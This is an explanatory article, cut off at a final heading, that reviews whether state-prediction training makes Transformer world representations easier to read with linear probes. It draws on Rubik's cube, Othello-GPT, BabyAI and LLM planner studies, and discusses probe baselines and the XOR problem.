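# Does training a Transformer to predict states make its internal representations easier to read with linear probes?

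## States, hidden activations and linear probes

A Transformer, the kind of neural network behind most current language models, takes in a sequence of symbols called tokens and predicts what comes next. Researchers also train small Transformers on puzzles and board games, with moves in place of words, because they know exactly what position each move leads to. Such a model can learn to pick good moves without receiving the resulting positions. It can also get extra training to output those positions. Some researchers argue that this extra training gives the model a better internal representation of its environment. Much of their evidence comes from linear probes, which are simple classifiers that try to recover the position from the model's internal numbers. Others doubt that models need the extra training, or that a better probe score means much.

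### The cube and its states

The most direct test uses Rubik's Cubes. In *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance*, Gupta, Leslie and colleagues (2025) trained Transformers to solve 2×2×2 and 3×3×3 cubes.

The state of an environment is its full condition at one step. For the small cube, the state is a list of 24 colours, one per square, with six possible colours. The large cube has 54 squares. An action is a turn of one face. The small cube allows 9 turns, because one corner stays fixed and only three faces move, and the large cube allows 18. The model's input is the scrambled cube, with one token per square, followed by one token per move, so a four-move solution of the small cube takes 24 + 4 = 28 tokens. The input doesn't include the colours after each move, so the model must compute them if it represents them.

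The input can be even simpler for board games. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a Transformer on the game Othello and gave it only the list of tiles where players had placed discs. Every game of Othello starts from the same four discs, so the moves alone determine the state of the board.

### One activation per layer and position

The Transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of 512 numbers in the small-cube model and 1,024 in the large-cube model. The first layer then computes a new vector at each position from the vectors at that position and earlier ones. Each later layer does the same with the previous layer's output. The small-cube model has 8 layers and the large-cube model has 16. Each vector a layer outputs is called a hidden activation. A model with $L$ layers and an input of $T$ tokens produces an $L \times T$ grid of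 hidden activations. For the 28-token example, the small-cube model produces 224 vectors of 512 numbers each.

Information moves through this grid only from left to right. A single pass through the model yields one vector per position, and the vector at position $t$ depends only on the tokens up to $t$ (*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, 2026). The activation at the third move thus depends only on the scramble and the first three moves, so it is the natural place to look for the state after three moves. An output layer converts the last layer's activation into a score for every possible next move.

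### Three ways to train the same model

In action-only training, the model gets a scrambled cube and a shortest solution, and learns to predict each next move. Training minimizes the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the correct move and has no term for colours.

State-prediction supervision adds a loss that trains the model to output the true state after each action. Gupta and colleagues did this with a state head, a set of small linear classifiers, one per square, that score the six colours from the last layer's activation. They used the head only during training.

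The researchers used state prediction in two ways. In state pretraining, the model first learns to predict the cube's colours along sequences of random moves, with the state head in place of the usual output layer. The researchers then remove the head, keep all the other weights and fine-tune the model on optimal moves. In joint training, the model has both output layers, and its loss is the equally weighted sum of the action and state losses. Joint training uses the same solution sequences as action-only training, so it adds only a loss, while state pretraining adds both a loss and data. In all three regimes, including action-only training, the input doesn't include the intermediate states.

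### What a linear probe computes

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the general method of training a classifier to predict some property from a model's internal representations. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the linear version and compared its probes to thermometers that measure a network at many points without affecting it.

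To probe a cube model, a researcher freezes its weights, runs it on many sequences and collects the activations at one layer and one position. Each activation $h$ goes into a pair with the true colour of one square at that step. The probe is a matrix $V$ with six rows, one per colour, and as many columns as $h$ has numbers. It computes six scores, the logits, and turns them into probabilities:

$$z = Vh, \qquad p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

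Training adjusts only $V$ to reduce the cross-entropy $-\log p_{c^*}$, where $c^*$ is the true colour. If the true colour gets a logit of 2 and the other five get 0, its probability is about 0.60 and the loss is about 0.52. If all six logits are equal, its probability is 1/6 and the loss is 1.79. Gupta and colleagues trained a separate probe for every square, layer and timestep.

A linear probe computes each logit as a weighted sum of the numbers in $h$, so it cannot combine two numbers by rules such as "if this one is high, ignore that one". This restriction is deliberate because, as Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) point out in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, success with a very complex decoder mostly shows that the input held enough information and that the network did not destroy it. The decoder itself may have worked out the property from that information. Linear probes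 are also easier to train, since their training problem is convex and has no bad local minima. For properties that vary continuously, such as a position in space, researchers fit a linear regression instead and report R-squared, the share of the variation that the probe accounts for.

### Scores and baselines

Probe accuracy is the share of held-out examples, which the probe did not train on, where the true answer gets the highest logit. Held-out examples matter because a probe with thousands of weights can memorise its training examples. Alain and Bengio warned that measurements become meaningless once a probe overfits. In the Othello work, Li and colleagues trained their probes on 80% of the examples and reported errors on the other 20%.

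Even a held-out score needs something to stand against. With six colours, one might put chance at 1/6, or 17%, but for these cubes that is too low. On the small cube the three squares of the fixed corner never change, so a probe gets them right with no information at all. Among the 21 stickers that do move, three colours appear four times each and the other three colours three times each. On a uniformly random cube, always guessing one of the commoner colours is right 4 times in 21. Averaged over all 24 squares, the score for knowing nothing is

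$$\frac{3 + 21 \times \tfrac{4}{21}}{24} = \frac{7}{24} \approx 29\%.$$

On the large cube, the six centre squares never move, so the same calculation gives 14/54, about 26%. States on the way to a solution are more predictable than random ones, so the actual baseline is probably somewhat higher.

Probes on an untrained network can be much more accurate than a constant guess, which makes them a stricter baseline. In Othello, with each tile labelled black, white or empty, always guessing "empty" is right about 53% of the time. Linear probes on the third layer of a randomly initialised network reached 72%, and probes on the same layer of a network trained on synthetic games reached 80%. The trained network's gain is about 27 points over the constant guess but only about 7 over the random network, which Li and colleagues treated as the key comparison. Random mixing alone can make some properties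 easier to read, as Alain and Bengio found when passing images of handwritten digits through untrained layers cut the probe's test error from 8% to 2%.

Researchers can also probe the input as a baseline. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg propose that a network has learned a representation only if no equally simple function could read the same information directly from its input. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, measure what the representation makes predictable beyond what the baseline explains.

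### Present, but not linearly decodable

A disc that is white on one side and black on the other can serve as a very small environment. Let the start state $a$ be 0 if the disc starts white side up and 1 if it starts black side up. Let the action $b$ be 1 if a player turns the disc over and 0 if not. The current state is the colour now showing, coded the same way. It equals the exclusive or (XOR) of $a$ and $b$, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1.

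| $a$ (start) | $b$ (turned over) | $a$ XOR $b$ (now) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 (white) |
| 0 | 1 | 1 (black) |
| 1 | 0 | 1 (black) |
| 1 | 1 | 0 (white) |

Suppose a model's activation is $h = (a, b)$. It holds everything needed to name the current colour. With two classes only the difference between the two logits matters, so a linear probe (with a constant offset $c$) comes down to one score, $w_1 a + w_2 b + c$, and answers "black" when the score is at least 0. To get all four rows right it would need

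- $c < 0$
- $w_2 + c \geq 0$
- $w_1 + c \geq 0$
- $w_1 + w_2 + c < 0$

Adding the middle two lines gives $w_1 + w_2 + 2c \geq 0$, hence $w_1 + w_2 + c \geq -c$. By the first line, $-c$ is positive, which contradicts the last line, so no choice of weights works. *Chapter 8*, a set of university lecture notes on the XOR problem, adds a geometric proof. When the cases are plotted, the segment joining the two white cases crosses the segment joining the two black ones, so no straight line can separate white from black.

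The linear model that minimizes squared error on these four rows outputs 0.5 for every row, as Kang shows in *L2 deep feedforward networks*. Minimizing cross-entropy gives the same result. The hand-picked linear rule "black if $a$ or $b$ is 1" does better, getting three of the four rows right. A linear rule can therefore score 75% on a property that no linear rule can fully recover, which is another reason to distrust middling accuracies.

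If the activation has a third coordinate that holds the XOR, the four cases become (0,0,0), (0,1,1), (1,0,1) and (1,1,0). A probe with weights (0, 0, 1) and offset −0.5 then produces the scores −0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5, which classify all four cases correctly. The third coordinate adds no information, since it can be computed from the other two, but it makes the XOR linearly decodable, meaning that a linear probe can recover it.

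A linear probe can read the XOR even if no single coordinate stores it. If the third number were the product $ab$, weights of (1, 1, −2) with the same offset would also work, because $a + b - 2ab$ equals the XOR. A single artificial neuron can compute that product as $\max(0, a + b - 1)$. In a real Transformer, the answer would more likely lie along a direction that combines hundreds of coordinates, and training the probe is a search for that direction.

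### What a probe of a cube model tests

A cube works like the disc but has more parts. After a turn, a given square has the colour that another square had before, and the move determines which one. The scramble and the moves fully determine its colour, but finding it requires looking up which square the colour came from, which a weighted sum of the tokens can't do in general.

The model's activations also preserve the information in its inputs. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) showed in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that a language model's representations contain exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the original sentence does, under the mild assumption that different inputs never produce identical vectors. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) have since proved a version of this assumption for the common left-to-right type of Transformer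 in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*. They showed that, with probability one, any two different inputs give different activations at the last position, both before and after training. They also compared the activations for 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, in several existing models and found no two identical. The cube models follow the same general design, that of GPT-2. The theorem does not strictly cover them, because it assumes ordinary gradient descent and Gupta and colleagues used a variant called AdamW, but there is little reason to expect a different outcome.

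In principle, a powerful enough decoder could take the activation at the third move, work back to the scramble and the three moves, run a cube simulator and print the state without error. It could do this whether the model was trained with state prediction, trained on actions alone or left with random weights. If a linear probe fails on any of these models, that is "not because the information is missing", as Nikolaou and colleagues put it. This argument applies only if the environment is deterministic and the input fully specifies it. With dice or hidden cards, a probe could fail for lack of information.

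Pimentel and colleagues concluded that, contrary to usual practice, one should use the strongest probe available to estimate how much information a representation holds. This is right about information, but for the cube the ideal probe would score 100% on every model, which makes the measurement useless for comparing them. Pimentel and colleagues also saw the need for a formal notion of how easy a property is to extract.

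Alain and Bengio designed their method to measure how easily information can be extracted from a layer. Later layers cannot add information about the input, yet in ResNet-50, an image classifier, the error of linear probes fell from 99% on the raw image to 31% near the output. The layers in between had put the image into a form in which a weighted sum could pick out the object. Similarly, probe accuracy on a cube model measures how far the model has already worked out the state, in linear form, at that layer and position.

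The probe's accuracy does not measure whether the model uses the result. In the disc example, the probe would still score 100% if later layers gave the third coordinate a weight of zero and chose their output from $a$ and $b$ in some other way.

Two questions remain. The first is whether state-prediction supervision raises probe accuracy above that of action-only training. The second is whether higher accuracy means the model has gained a representation that its own later computation, further training or a planner can use, or only that training with a linear state head has arranged the activations to suit a linear probe.

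## The case that predicting states improves the representation

Gupta and colleagues argue that training a Transformer to predict states gives it a better representation of the cube than training it on actions alone. Their main evidence is that linear probes read the state more accurately from models trained to predict states. They also report that these models' moves are easier to steer by changing the activations, and that they gain more from later reinforcement learning.

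### Why action labels might teach too little about the state

Predicting states should improve the representation because identifying a state takes more information than identifying a move. The small cube has 3,674,160 reachable states but only nine moves, so on average each move is a correct answer in more than 400,000 states. A model can lower its action loss by finding features that those states share, and it may never need to work out all 24 colours. Identifying one of nine moves takes at most $\log_2 9 \approx 3.2$ bits, while identifying one state takes $\log_2 3{,}674{,}160 \approx 21.8$ bits. The large cube has 18 moves and about $4.3 \times 10^{19}$ states, so a move takes at most 4.2 bits and a state about 65.

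A loss on the state supplies the missing detail because it penalises the model for every wrong square after every move, even when the square doesn't affect which move should come next.

The state head is too small to work out the colours by itself. On the small cube it has 24 × 6 × 512 = 73,728 weights, while the eight layers below it have about 25 million, by the usual estimate of $12d^2$ weights per Transformer layer, where $d$ is the activation length. The head is also linear, so it can't look up which square a colour came from. The layers below have to compute the colours and arrange them so that a weighted sum can extract them.

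In joint training, the output layer for actions receives the same activation as the state head, so the colours are also available for choosing the next move. In state pretraining, fine-tuning starts from weights that already compute the colours.

### The two cubes and their data

The first version of the study covered only the small cube. Lee (2026), in *Publications*, lists it as a spotlight paper at a workshop on mechanistic interpretability at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, in December 2025. Lee and the three other authors called it work in progress, and the first limitation they gave was that they had tested only one model on one task.

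The later version adds the 3×3×3 cube and a larger model, with about 200 million weights by the same estimate. It also adds a set of runs that vary only the amount of state pretraining, and a study of how to divide a fixed amount of data between pretraining and fine-tuning. Its conclusion is firmer, stating that state pretraining leads to more robust representations, whereas the workshop version stated that it "can lead to" a more robust world model.

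The small cube has few enough states that Gupta and colleagues could list them all with their shortest solutions. Their test set has 114,606 scrambles that are 3 to 11 moves from solved, and about 85% of these are 8 or 9 moves away. About 17% of all small-cube states are ten moves from solved, but only 394 of the test scrambles (0.34%) are. They treat their results at that distance as indicative only, and they leave out distance 11, which has four test cubes.

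The large cube has too many states to list, so Gupta and colleagues started from its hardest positions. No position needs more than 20 moves to solve, and Rokicki, Kociemba and colleagues reported in *God's Number is 20* that they had found about twelve million positions that need all 20. They also released a list of known 20-move positions, which Gupta and colleagues used to build their training data.

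A cube 20 moves from solved supplies many examples, because each move of a shortest solution brings it one move closer to solved, and the remaining moves are a shortest solution from there. Collecting these examples gave 16,556,726 distinct pairs of a scramble and a solution. The researchers kept at most 222,116 pairs for each distance, which left 3.6 million spread evenly over distances 5 to 20, plus a small number of easier ones.

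They also checked that the models could not have memorised the test cubes. The test solutions pass through 363,735 states that are more than three moves from solved, and none of these states appears in any training solution. Overlap closer to the solved cube is hard to avoid, because only a few thousand states are that close.

The training data for each cube has two parts, $D_1$ and $D_2$. All three training regimes use $D_1$. The researchers then left the model as it was, added $D_2$ to its supervised training, or used $D_2$ for reinforcement learning. Combining the three regimes with these three options gives nine configurations per cube, each run with five random seeds.

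### The losses

Let $h_t$ be the last layer's activation after $t$ moves. For square $j$, with true colour $c_{t,j}$ and the state head's weight matrix $W_j$ for that square, the state loss is

$$\ell^{\text{state}}_{t,j} = -\log \left[\mathrm{softmax}(W_j h_t)\right]_{c_{t,j}},$$

where softmax turns the six scores into probabilities, as in a probe. Joint training combines these terms over all squares and steps and adds the result to the action loss with a weight of 1.

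Suppose a model gives the correct next move a probability of 0.9 but gives white and yellow equal probability for one particular square. Its action loss is $-\log 0.9 \approx 0.11$. If the colour of that square doesn't affect the best move, learning it wouldn't reduce the loss in action-only training. The joint loss adds a term of $-\log 0.5 \approx 0.69$ for that square, so training pushes the model to predict the colour correctly.

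### What the probes found

Over five seeds, models trained to predict states had higher probe accuracy than action-only models on both cubes. Each layer and square had its own probe, so each timestep needed 8 × 24 = 192 probes for the small-cube model and 16 × 54 = 864 for the large-cube model.

The runs that varied the amount of pretraining give a rough idea of the size of the effect. For these, Gupta and colleagues split $D_1$ in half, so that pretraining never took data away from fine-tuning. They fine-tuned every model on the actions in one half for three epochs (passes through the data). For state pretraining, each model used between none and all of the other half, in steps of an eighth, for one to five epochs. This gave 41 models per cube, including one with no pretraining.

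On the small cube, probe accuracy was 0.39 without state pretraining and 0.75 after five epochs of pretraining on an eighth of the pool. More pretraining raised accuracy further, but by less and less, and 34 of the 40 pretrained models scored about 0.70 or higher. On the large cube, accuracy was 0.56 without pretraining. It rose and levelled off in the same way, and 34 of the 40 pretrained models scored about 0.62 or higher.

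The amount of training alone is unlikely to explain the rise from 0.39 to 0.75, because the pretrained model processed only about a fifth more examples than the baseline. An eighth of the pool is a sixteenth of $D_1$, so five epochs of pretraining equal about 0.31 of a pass through $D_1$, while fine-tuning takes 1.5 passes.

The researchers probed the model after fine-tuning, for which they had removed the state head and trained for three epochs on a loss with no term for colours. Fine-tuning could have overwritten the model's representation of the colours, but it mostly did not. One explanation is that representing the colours helps the model choose moves. Another is that three epochs at a low learning rate were too few to erase the representation.

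There are several reasons not to rely too heavily on the exact figures. Each comes from one training run, so the five-seed comparison is better evidence that the effect is real. Each is also a mean over the last four layers and all timesteps. Four layers are half of the small-cube model but only a quarter of the large-cube model, so the figures for the two cubes are not quite comparable. An action-only model might also represent the state most clearly in its middle layers and use the last ones to choose a move, in which case a mean over the last layers would understate how clearly it represents the state.

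The bigger problem is the small fine-tuning budget. The small-cube model with a probe accuracy of 0.39 solved only about one test cube in ten thousand, so it had barely learned the task. Its low score reflects only a little action training, and a competent action-only model might score much higher. The large-cube baseline solved 12% of its test cubes, which were at most 11 moves from solved, and had the higher probe accuracy of the two baselines.

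Even an accuracy of 0.75 is not enough to read the whole cube reliably. The probes always get the three squares that never move right, so an average of 0.75 over 24 squares means about 0.71 on the 21 that do move. If errors on different squares were independent, the probes would get all 21 right less than once in a thousand times. The errors are probably correlated, since each corner piece has three squares, but most readings would still contain mistakes.

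### How much of the score is guessing

On uniformly random cubes, a constant guess for each square already scores about 0.29 on the small cube and 0.26 on the large one. Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, uses a simple correction for guessing. The recovery of a probe is the share of the possible improvement over guessing that it achieves:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{accuracy} - \text{guess}}{1 - \text{guess}}.$$

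If guessing gives an accuracy of 0.29, the small-cube baseline closes about 14% of the gap between guessing and perfect accuracy, the large-cube baseline about 41%, and the pretrained model about 65%. The pretrained model's accuracy is not quite double the small-cube baseline's, but it closes more than four times as much of the gap.

These floors apply only to random cubes, and the states on the way to a solution are not random. Turning one face of a solved small cube changes the colours of eight of its 24 squares. A probe that always guesses the solved colours is therefore always right on the solved cube and right 67% of the time one move away. Two moves away, it is right 43% of the time on average, because ten squares still match, or twelve if both moves were half turns.

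Over a nine-move solution this adds up. Take 0.29 as the floor for the states that are three to eight moves away, and add the three easy states at the end:

$$\frac{6 \times 0.29 + 0.43 + 0.67 + 1}{9} \approx 0.43.$$

The baseline's 0.39 is no better than guessing if the average covers complete solutions down to the solved cube, but somewhat better than guessing if it covers mostly states further from the solved cube.

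A higher floor doesn't weaken the case for state prediction, because it makes the relative gain larger. With a floor of 0.35, for example, the baseline's recovery falls from 14% to 6%, while the pretrained model's falls only from 65% to 62%. A higher floor also suggests that the baseline had learned almost nothing that a probe could read, which fits with its near-total failure to solve cubes.

### What each comparison isolates

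State pretraining adds both state labels and random-move sequences, so either could explain its higher probe accuracy. Random moves cover a wider range of states than shortest solutions, which always move towards the solved cube. In the last steps of a solution, the cube is nearly solved and a model can guess many colours without tracking the moves, but on random sequences it has to work out what each turn does.

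The random sequences are very unlikely to have produced the gain without the state labels. Nothing about a cube helps to predict a random move, so an action loss on these sequences would teach the model very little. But the gain might depend on combining the labels with the varied sequences. The study did not pretrain a model on only the states along shortest solutions, which would test this.

Joint training is the cleaner comparison because it adds no new data that could explain its higher probe accuracy. It also improved performance. On the large cube, after supervised training on $D_1$, jointly trained models solved 25.7% of the test cubes, compared with 14.7% for action-only models. This suggests that the state loss does more than rearrange activations in a way that makes them easier to probe.

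The two may still differ in how long they trained. In the five-seed experiments, each run stopped once its validation results had failed to improve for a set number of checks. The joint loss includes colour predictions, which may keep improving after move predictions have stopped, so joint runs may have trained for longer. The runs that varied the amount of pretraining avoid this problem because their number of epochs was set in advance, but they did not include joint training.

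It is harder to tell whether the gains come from learning the correct states or from some other effect of an added objective. Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) designed controls for this question in a different setting in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*. They trained a seven-billion-parameter language model to act in ALFWorld, a text environment with household tasks such as heating an apple and putting it in the bin. In one condition, they rewarded the model for correctly predicting the next observation. In another, they scored its predictions against a real observation from a different moment. In a third, a coin flip decided the reward.

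| Training | Correct predictions | Tasks solved in one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 11.5% |
| True observations | 57.0% | 37.3% |
| Mismatched observations | 27.3% | 34.6% |
| Coin-flip reward | 52.8% | 30.4% |

These results are for prompts that listed the available actions. Correct observations helped a little, but training without them produced most of the improvement. When the prompts did not list the actions, the model trained on correct observations did worst of the three. It solved 9.0% of tasks in one attempt, compared with 14.5% for mismatched observations and 14.3% for the coin flip. Che and colleagues found that all the trained models compared more candidate actions and got stuck in loops less often, whether or not the observations were correct.

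The cube study has no equivalent control, such as a joint-training run in which the colours come from another cube's solution. I would not expect this to matter much for probe accuracy, and the ALFWorld experiment doesn't suggest it would. Wrong targets made that model's predictions worse than the untrained model's, so they are a poor way to teach the right state. The control matters more for the performance gains, because without it the rise from 14.7% to 25.7% could come partly from the added objective itself, not only from the correct colours.

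### Where state supervision helps most

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that both cubes belong to one family of synthetic tasks, with deterministic moves, known intermediate states and an exact measure of success. They also want more measures of how much the models rely on the state, such as the mutual information between a model's predictions and the state that a probe reads from the model.

Allchin's experiments offer a test on other tasks. The agents were small recurrent networks that interacted with hidden automata, which are machines that move between a fixed set of states as symbols arrive. The agent saw every symbol and chose about half of them; the rest were random. It never saw the state, and it got a reward only if the automaton finished in an accepting state. In the parity task, the agent had to finish with an even number of 1s. This task has the same structure as a disc that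 a player keeps turning over or leaving alone.

When Allchin trained the same networks to predict the state directly, they tracked it perfectly, so any failure under reward alone was a failure of learning. With a weak reinforcement learning algorithm, the probes did only about 0.02 better than always guessing the most common state, both on parity and on a task that required tracking a remainder after division by 3. Adding a loss on the true state raised that margin to 0.28 on parity and 0.36 on remainders.

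With five times as much training, the agents without the added loss improved from 0.02 to 0.34 on remainders, almost catching up with the agents that had it, but stayed at 0.02 on parity. A stronger algorithm did better on both tasks. It achieved most of the probe gain that the added loss gave when there were two or three states, but only about a third when there were eleven. The added loss therefore helped most where the agent would otherwise have learned little about the state, either because training was weak or because there were many states to track.

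Every turn of a cube can be undone, so the same turn never takes two different states to the same result. Automata with this property are called permutation automata. Allchin found the property to be a warning sign that agents trained on reward alone will fail the state probe. In a test on new automata, these agents failed on 86 of 103 permutation automata, though they also failed on some automata without the property.

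The parallel with the cube is limited because the agents were recurrent networks, not Transformers, and got one reward at the end of each episode, whereas an action-only cube model gets a much richer signal, the correct move at every step. Still, the two tasks show why a low probe score after brief training is ambiguous. Three epochs of fine-tuning are too few to tell whether the small-cube baseline, at 0.39, only needed more training, like the remainder agents, or would not have improved with more, like the parity agents. The five-seed comparison is more informative because its action-only models trained until they stopped improving, and their probe accuracy was still lower.

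## The case that predicting actions is often enough

On the cube, models trained on actions alone had low probe accuracy, 0.39 and 0.56 in the short runs. In Othello, linear probes could read the state almost without error after action-only training, probably because predicting a legal Othello move requires some knowledge of the board, whereas every turn of a cube is legal in every state. Studies of navigation and planning also found that models trained on actions represent much of the state, although their evidence is harder to interpret.

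### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players, Black and White, take turns placing discs of their colour on an 8×8 board. A legal move places a disc on an empty square and traps one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. One move can change many squares, and a disc can change colour many times in a game, so the list of moves does not directly show which player holds each square.

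Li and colleagues' model, Othello-GPT, has 8 layers and activations of 512 numbers, the same dimensions as the small-cube model. They trained it on 20 million games of random legal moves, with no loss term for the board state. Its top prediction was illegal 93% of the time before training and 0.01% of the time afterwards. Memorised games can't explain this, because a version trained without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

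Linear probes for black, white and empty squares did little better on this model than on an untrained one. Even at the best layer, they got 20.4% of squares wrong, or about 13 of the board's 64. Nonlinear probes with one hidden layer got only 1.7% wrong, or about one square. Their error on an untrained network never fell below 25%, so they were not simply working out the board from the moves on their own. Li and colleagues concluded that the model represented the board, but not linearly.

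### The choice of labels

The linear probes did badly because of their labels. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. With these labels, linear probes on the same trained model got 0.4% of squares wrong at the best layer, compared with 25% for linear probes and 1.3% for nonlinear probes using the old labels.

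The reason is the XOR problem again. Let $m$ be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move, and let $w$ be 1 if white is about to move. The disc is black when exactly one of them is 1:

| $m$ (mine) | $w$ (white to move) | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | white |
| 0 | 1 | black |
| 1 | 0 | black |
| 1 | 1 | white |

If the activation stores $m$ and $w$ along separate directions, a linear probe can read the owner of the disc but not its colour. A nonlinear probe can combine the two, which is why it succeeded with the old labels.

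Predicting legal moves is simpler if the model represents each disc's owner rather than its colour. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu, 2023) points out that the rules for a legal move depend only on which discs are the player's own and which are the opponent's. A model that represents owners can therefore apply one rule on every turn instead of separate rules for black and white.

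This particular problem can't explain the low scores on the cube, which has no players. Gupta and colleagues also trained a separate probe for each timestep, which would largely have solved the problem in Othello, since the same player nearly always moves at a given step. But a similar problem could arise with the cube. A model might represent which corner piece is in each place separately from how that piece is twisted. The colour of a square depends on both together, so a linear probe for colours could fail even if linear probes for pieces and twists would succeed. A low score for one set of labels is therefore weak evidence that a model does not represent the state.

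The linear score for colours, about 75%, is roughly what a probe would get by recognising every empty square and guessing the colour of every disc at random. About 53% of squares are empty, so such a probe would score about 53 + 47/2 ≈ 76%. Recognising the empty squares is easy for a linear probe with access to the moves, because every move fills one square and no disc ever leaves the board, which makes occupancy a linear function of the moves. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) proposes judging probe scores against a floor of this kind, set by what can already be predicted from simple inputs. The floor is also about 76% when discs are labelled "mine" and "yours", but there the linear probes reached 99.6%, about 98% of the way from the floor to a perfect score.

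Part of that score also takes little computation, since Hazineh and colleagues found that linear probes were already 90.8% accurate after the first layer. Accuracy rose to 99.5% in the later layers, which cut the errors from about six squares per board to about one square in every three boards.

The result holds beyond the original model. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, changed the rules of Othello and found that linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" worked for each variant they tried. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, used a method that doesn't rely on linear probes and found that seven language models learned the board's layout from moves.

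### Detecting broken rules

A world model includes how actions change the state, so reading the board from a model's activations tests only part of it. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, asked whether Othello-GPT's activations also show when a move breaks the rules. They took positions from random legal games and replaced the move played with an illegal one, so the legal and illegal inputs in each pair differed by a single token. Some illegal moves put a disc on an occupied square, some trapped no discs, and some would have been legal only for the other player.

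A linear probe on the activation at that move distinguished legal moves from illegal ones with 89% accuracy (chance is 50%). A second linear probe, trained to also identify the broken rule, was 78% accurate (chance is 25%). A linear probe for the board on the same layer was 99.4% accurate.

Othello-GPT had never trained on an illegal move, so training did not directly reward it for marking one. That may be why the legality probe was less accurate than the board probe. Cao and colleagues also tried to detect illegal moves without labels, by measuring how far the activation moved from one step to the next. Given one legal and one illegal move, this method ranked them correctly only about 68% of the time, or about 75% when they first used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few learned features. The linear probe ranked them correctly 94% of the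 time, so the information is in the activations, but reading it well takes labelled examples.

### Navigation without seeing the states

Every game of Othello starts from the same board, but the starting state varies in the cube task and in a navigation study by Yun, Zeng and colleagues (2023), *Emergence of Abstract State Representations in Embodied Sequence Modeling*. They used BabyAI, a simulated grid in which an agent follows instructions such as "go to the grey key", and trained two kinds of Transformer on a million successful runs to predict the agent's next action. One kind received the full grid state at every step. The other received only the starting state, the instruction and the actions so far, much like an action-only cube model.

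The probes had to recover the current grid from the activation at the latest action. For the agent's location, the table gives the percentage of correct answers. For objects, it gives mean average precision, a score out of 100 that weights each type or colour equally so the many empty cells don't dominate it. These results are for a single room.

| What the probe predicts | Copying the starting grid | Model given every state | Model given the starting state |
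|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's location | 7.4 | 97.8 | 99.5 |
| Object types, whole grid | 82.2 | 56.6 | 64.4 |
| Object colours, whole grid | 80.1 | 48.5 | 67.4 |
| Object types near the agent | 39.8 | 84.4 | 75.2 |
| Object colours near the agent | 23.2 | 83.4 | 75.1 |

The model that did not receive the intermediate states tracked the agent almost perfectly, and scored higher on the whole grid than the model that received every state. Yun and colleagues suggest that a model can look up the current state when needed if it is in the input, but otherwise has to carry it in its activations.

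In a harder environment with four rooms, the model without intermediate states still located the agent 99.0% of the time. It did worse than the other model on objects, especially those near the agent, where it scored 74.7 for types and the other model scored 98.5. It also completed fewer tasks.

This study supports a narrower claim than the Othello work. Its probes were nonlinear, so they don't show that the state was linearly decodable. The model without intermediate states also received the final state in half of its training examples, because the task proved too hard otherwise. Over the whole grid, copying the starting grid was more accurate than either model's probes, since few objects ever move. The two models differed in whether they received intermediate states as input, and neither had to predict a state, so the study can't show what a loss on the state would have added.

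When Yun and colleagues trained the model without instructions, its score for colours across the grid fell from 67.4 to 21.4, close to the 19.7 of an untrained network. It still located the agent 88.1% of the time. Colour affects the right action only if an instruction mentions a colour, and without instructions the model learned almost nothing about it.

### Language models that write plans

Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026), in *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, compared action-only training with training that included states. They fine-tuned gemma2-9b-instruct, a nine-billion-parameter language model, on two planning tasks. In Blocksworld, a robot arm rearranges blocks into a required stack. In Logistics, an aeroplane delivers packages.

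A state in these tasks is a list of facts, called predicates, such as "block 1 is on block 2" or "the arm is empty". An action is valid only if certain predicates are true. For example, the arm can pick up a block only if the arm is empty and nothing is on the block.

Each training example gave a goal, a starting state and a sequence of valid actions. The sequences came from one of three sources:

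- **Optimal plans** came from a standard planning program.
- **Random walks** were two to five random valid actions, with the final state serving as the goal.
- **Random walk++** plans were random walks that never returned to a state they had already visited.

Emami and colleagues used the same number of plans from each source, about 22,000 for Blocksworld and 16,000 for Logistics, and trained each model with three random seeds. The action-only models reached the goal in 99.2% of new problems of the same size.

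They also trained versions on text with the full state written out between actions. The model had to predict these states as text, so this is a form of state-prediction supervision, related to adding partial states to chess transcripts. Unlike a state head, it leaves each state in the input, so the model can use it when choosing later actions. The longer texts were harder to learn from. Some of these models reached the goal in only 2% to 5% of Logistics problems, though extra training data raised the average across the affected models to 97%.

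#### Probes for valid actions

To test the representations, Emami and colleagues stopped each generated plan at a random step and appended every possible next action, one at a time. A linear probe then classified each action as valid or invalid from the activations at that action. Often more than 90% of the actions were invalid, so a probe that labeled every action invalid would have high accuracy. The researchers therefore used the F1 score, which is high only if the probe finds most of the valid actions with few false alarms. It ranges from 0, for a probe that never labels an action valid, to 1, for a perfect probe.

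The probes reached an F1 of about 1.0 in the middle and upper layers for all three sources of plans. Writing out the states made no significant difference.

This is good evidence that a model can have a linearly decodable representation of validity without predicting states. It is weaker evidence that state prediction adds nothing, because scores near 1.0 leave little room for improvement. It is also unclear whether the fine-tuning produced the representation, because the original model had already trained on a vast amount of text and code, and Emami and colleagues did not probe it before fine-tuning.

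#### Probes for the state itself

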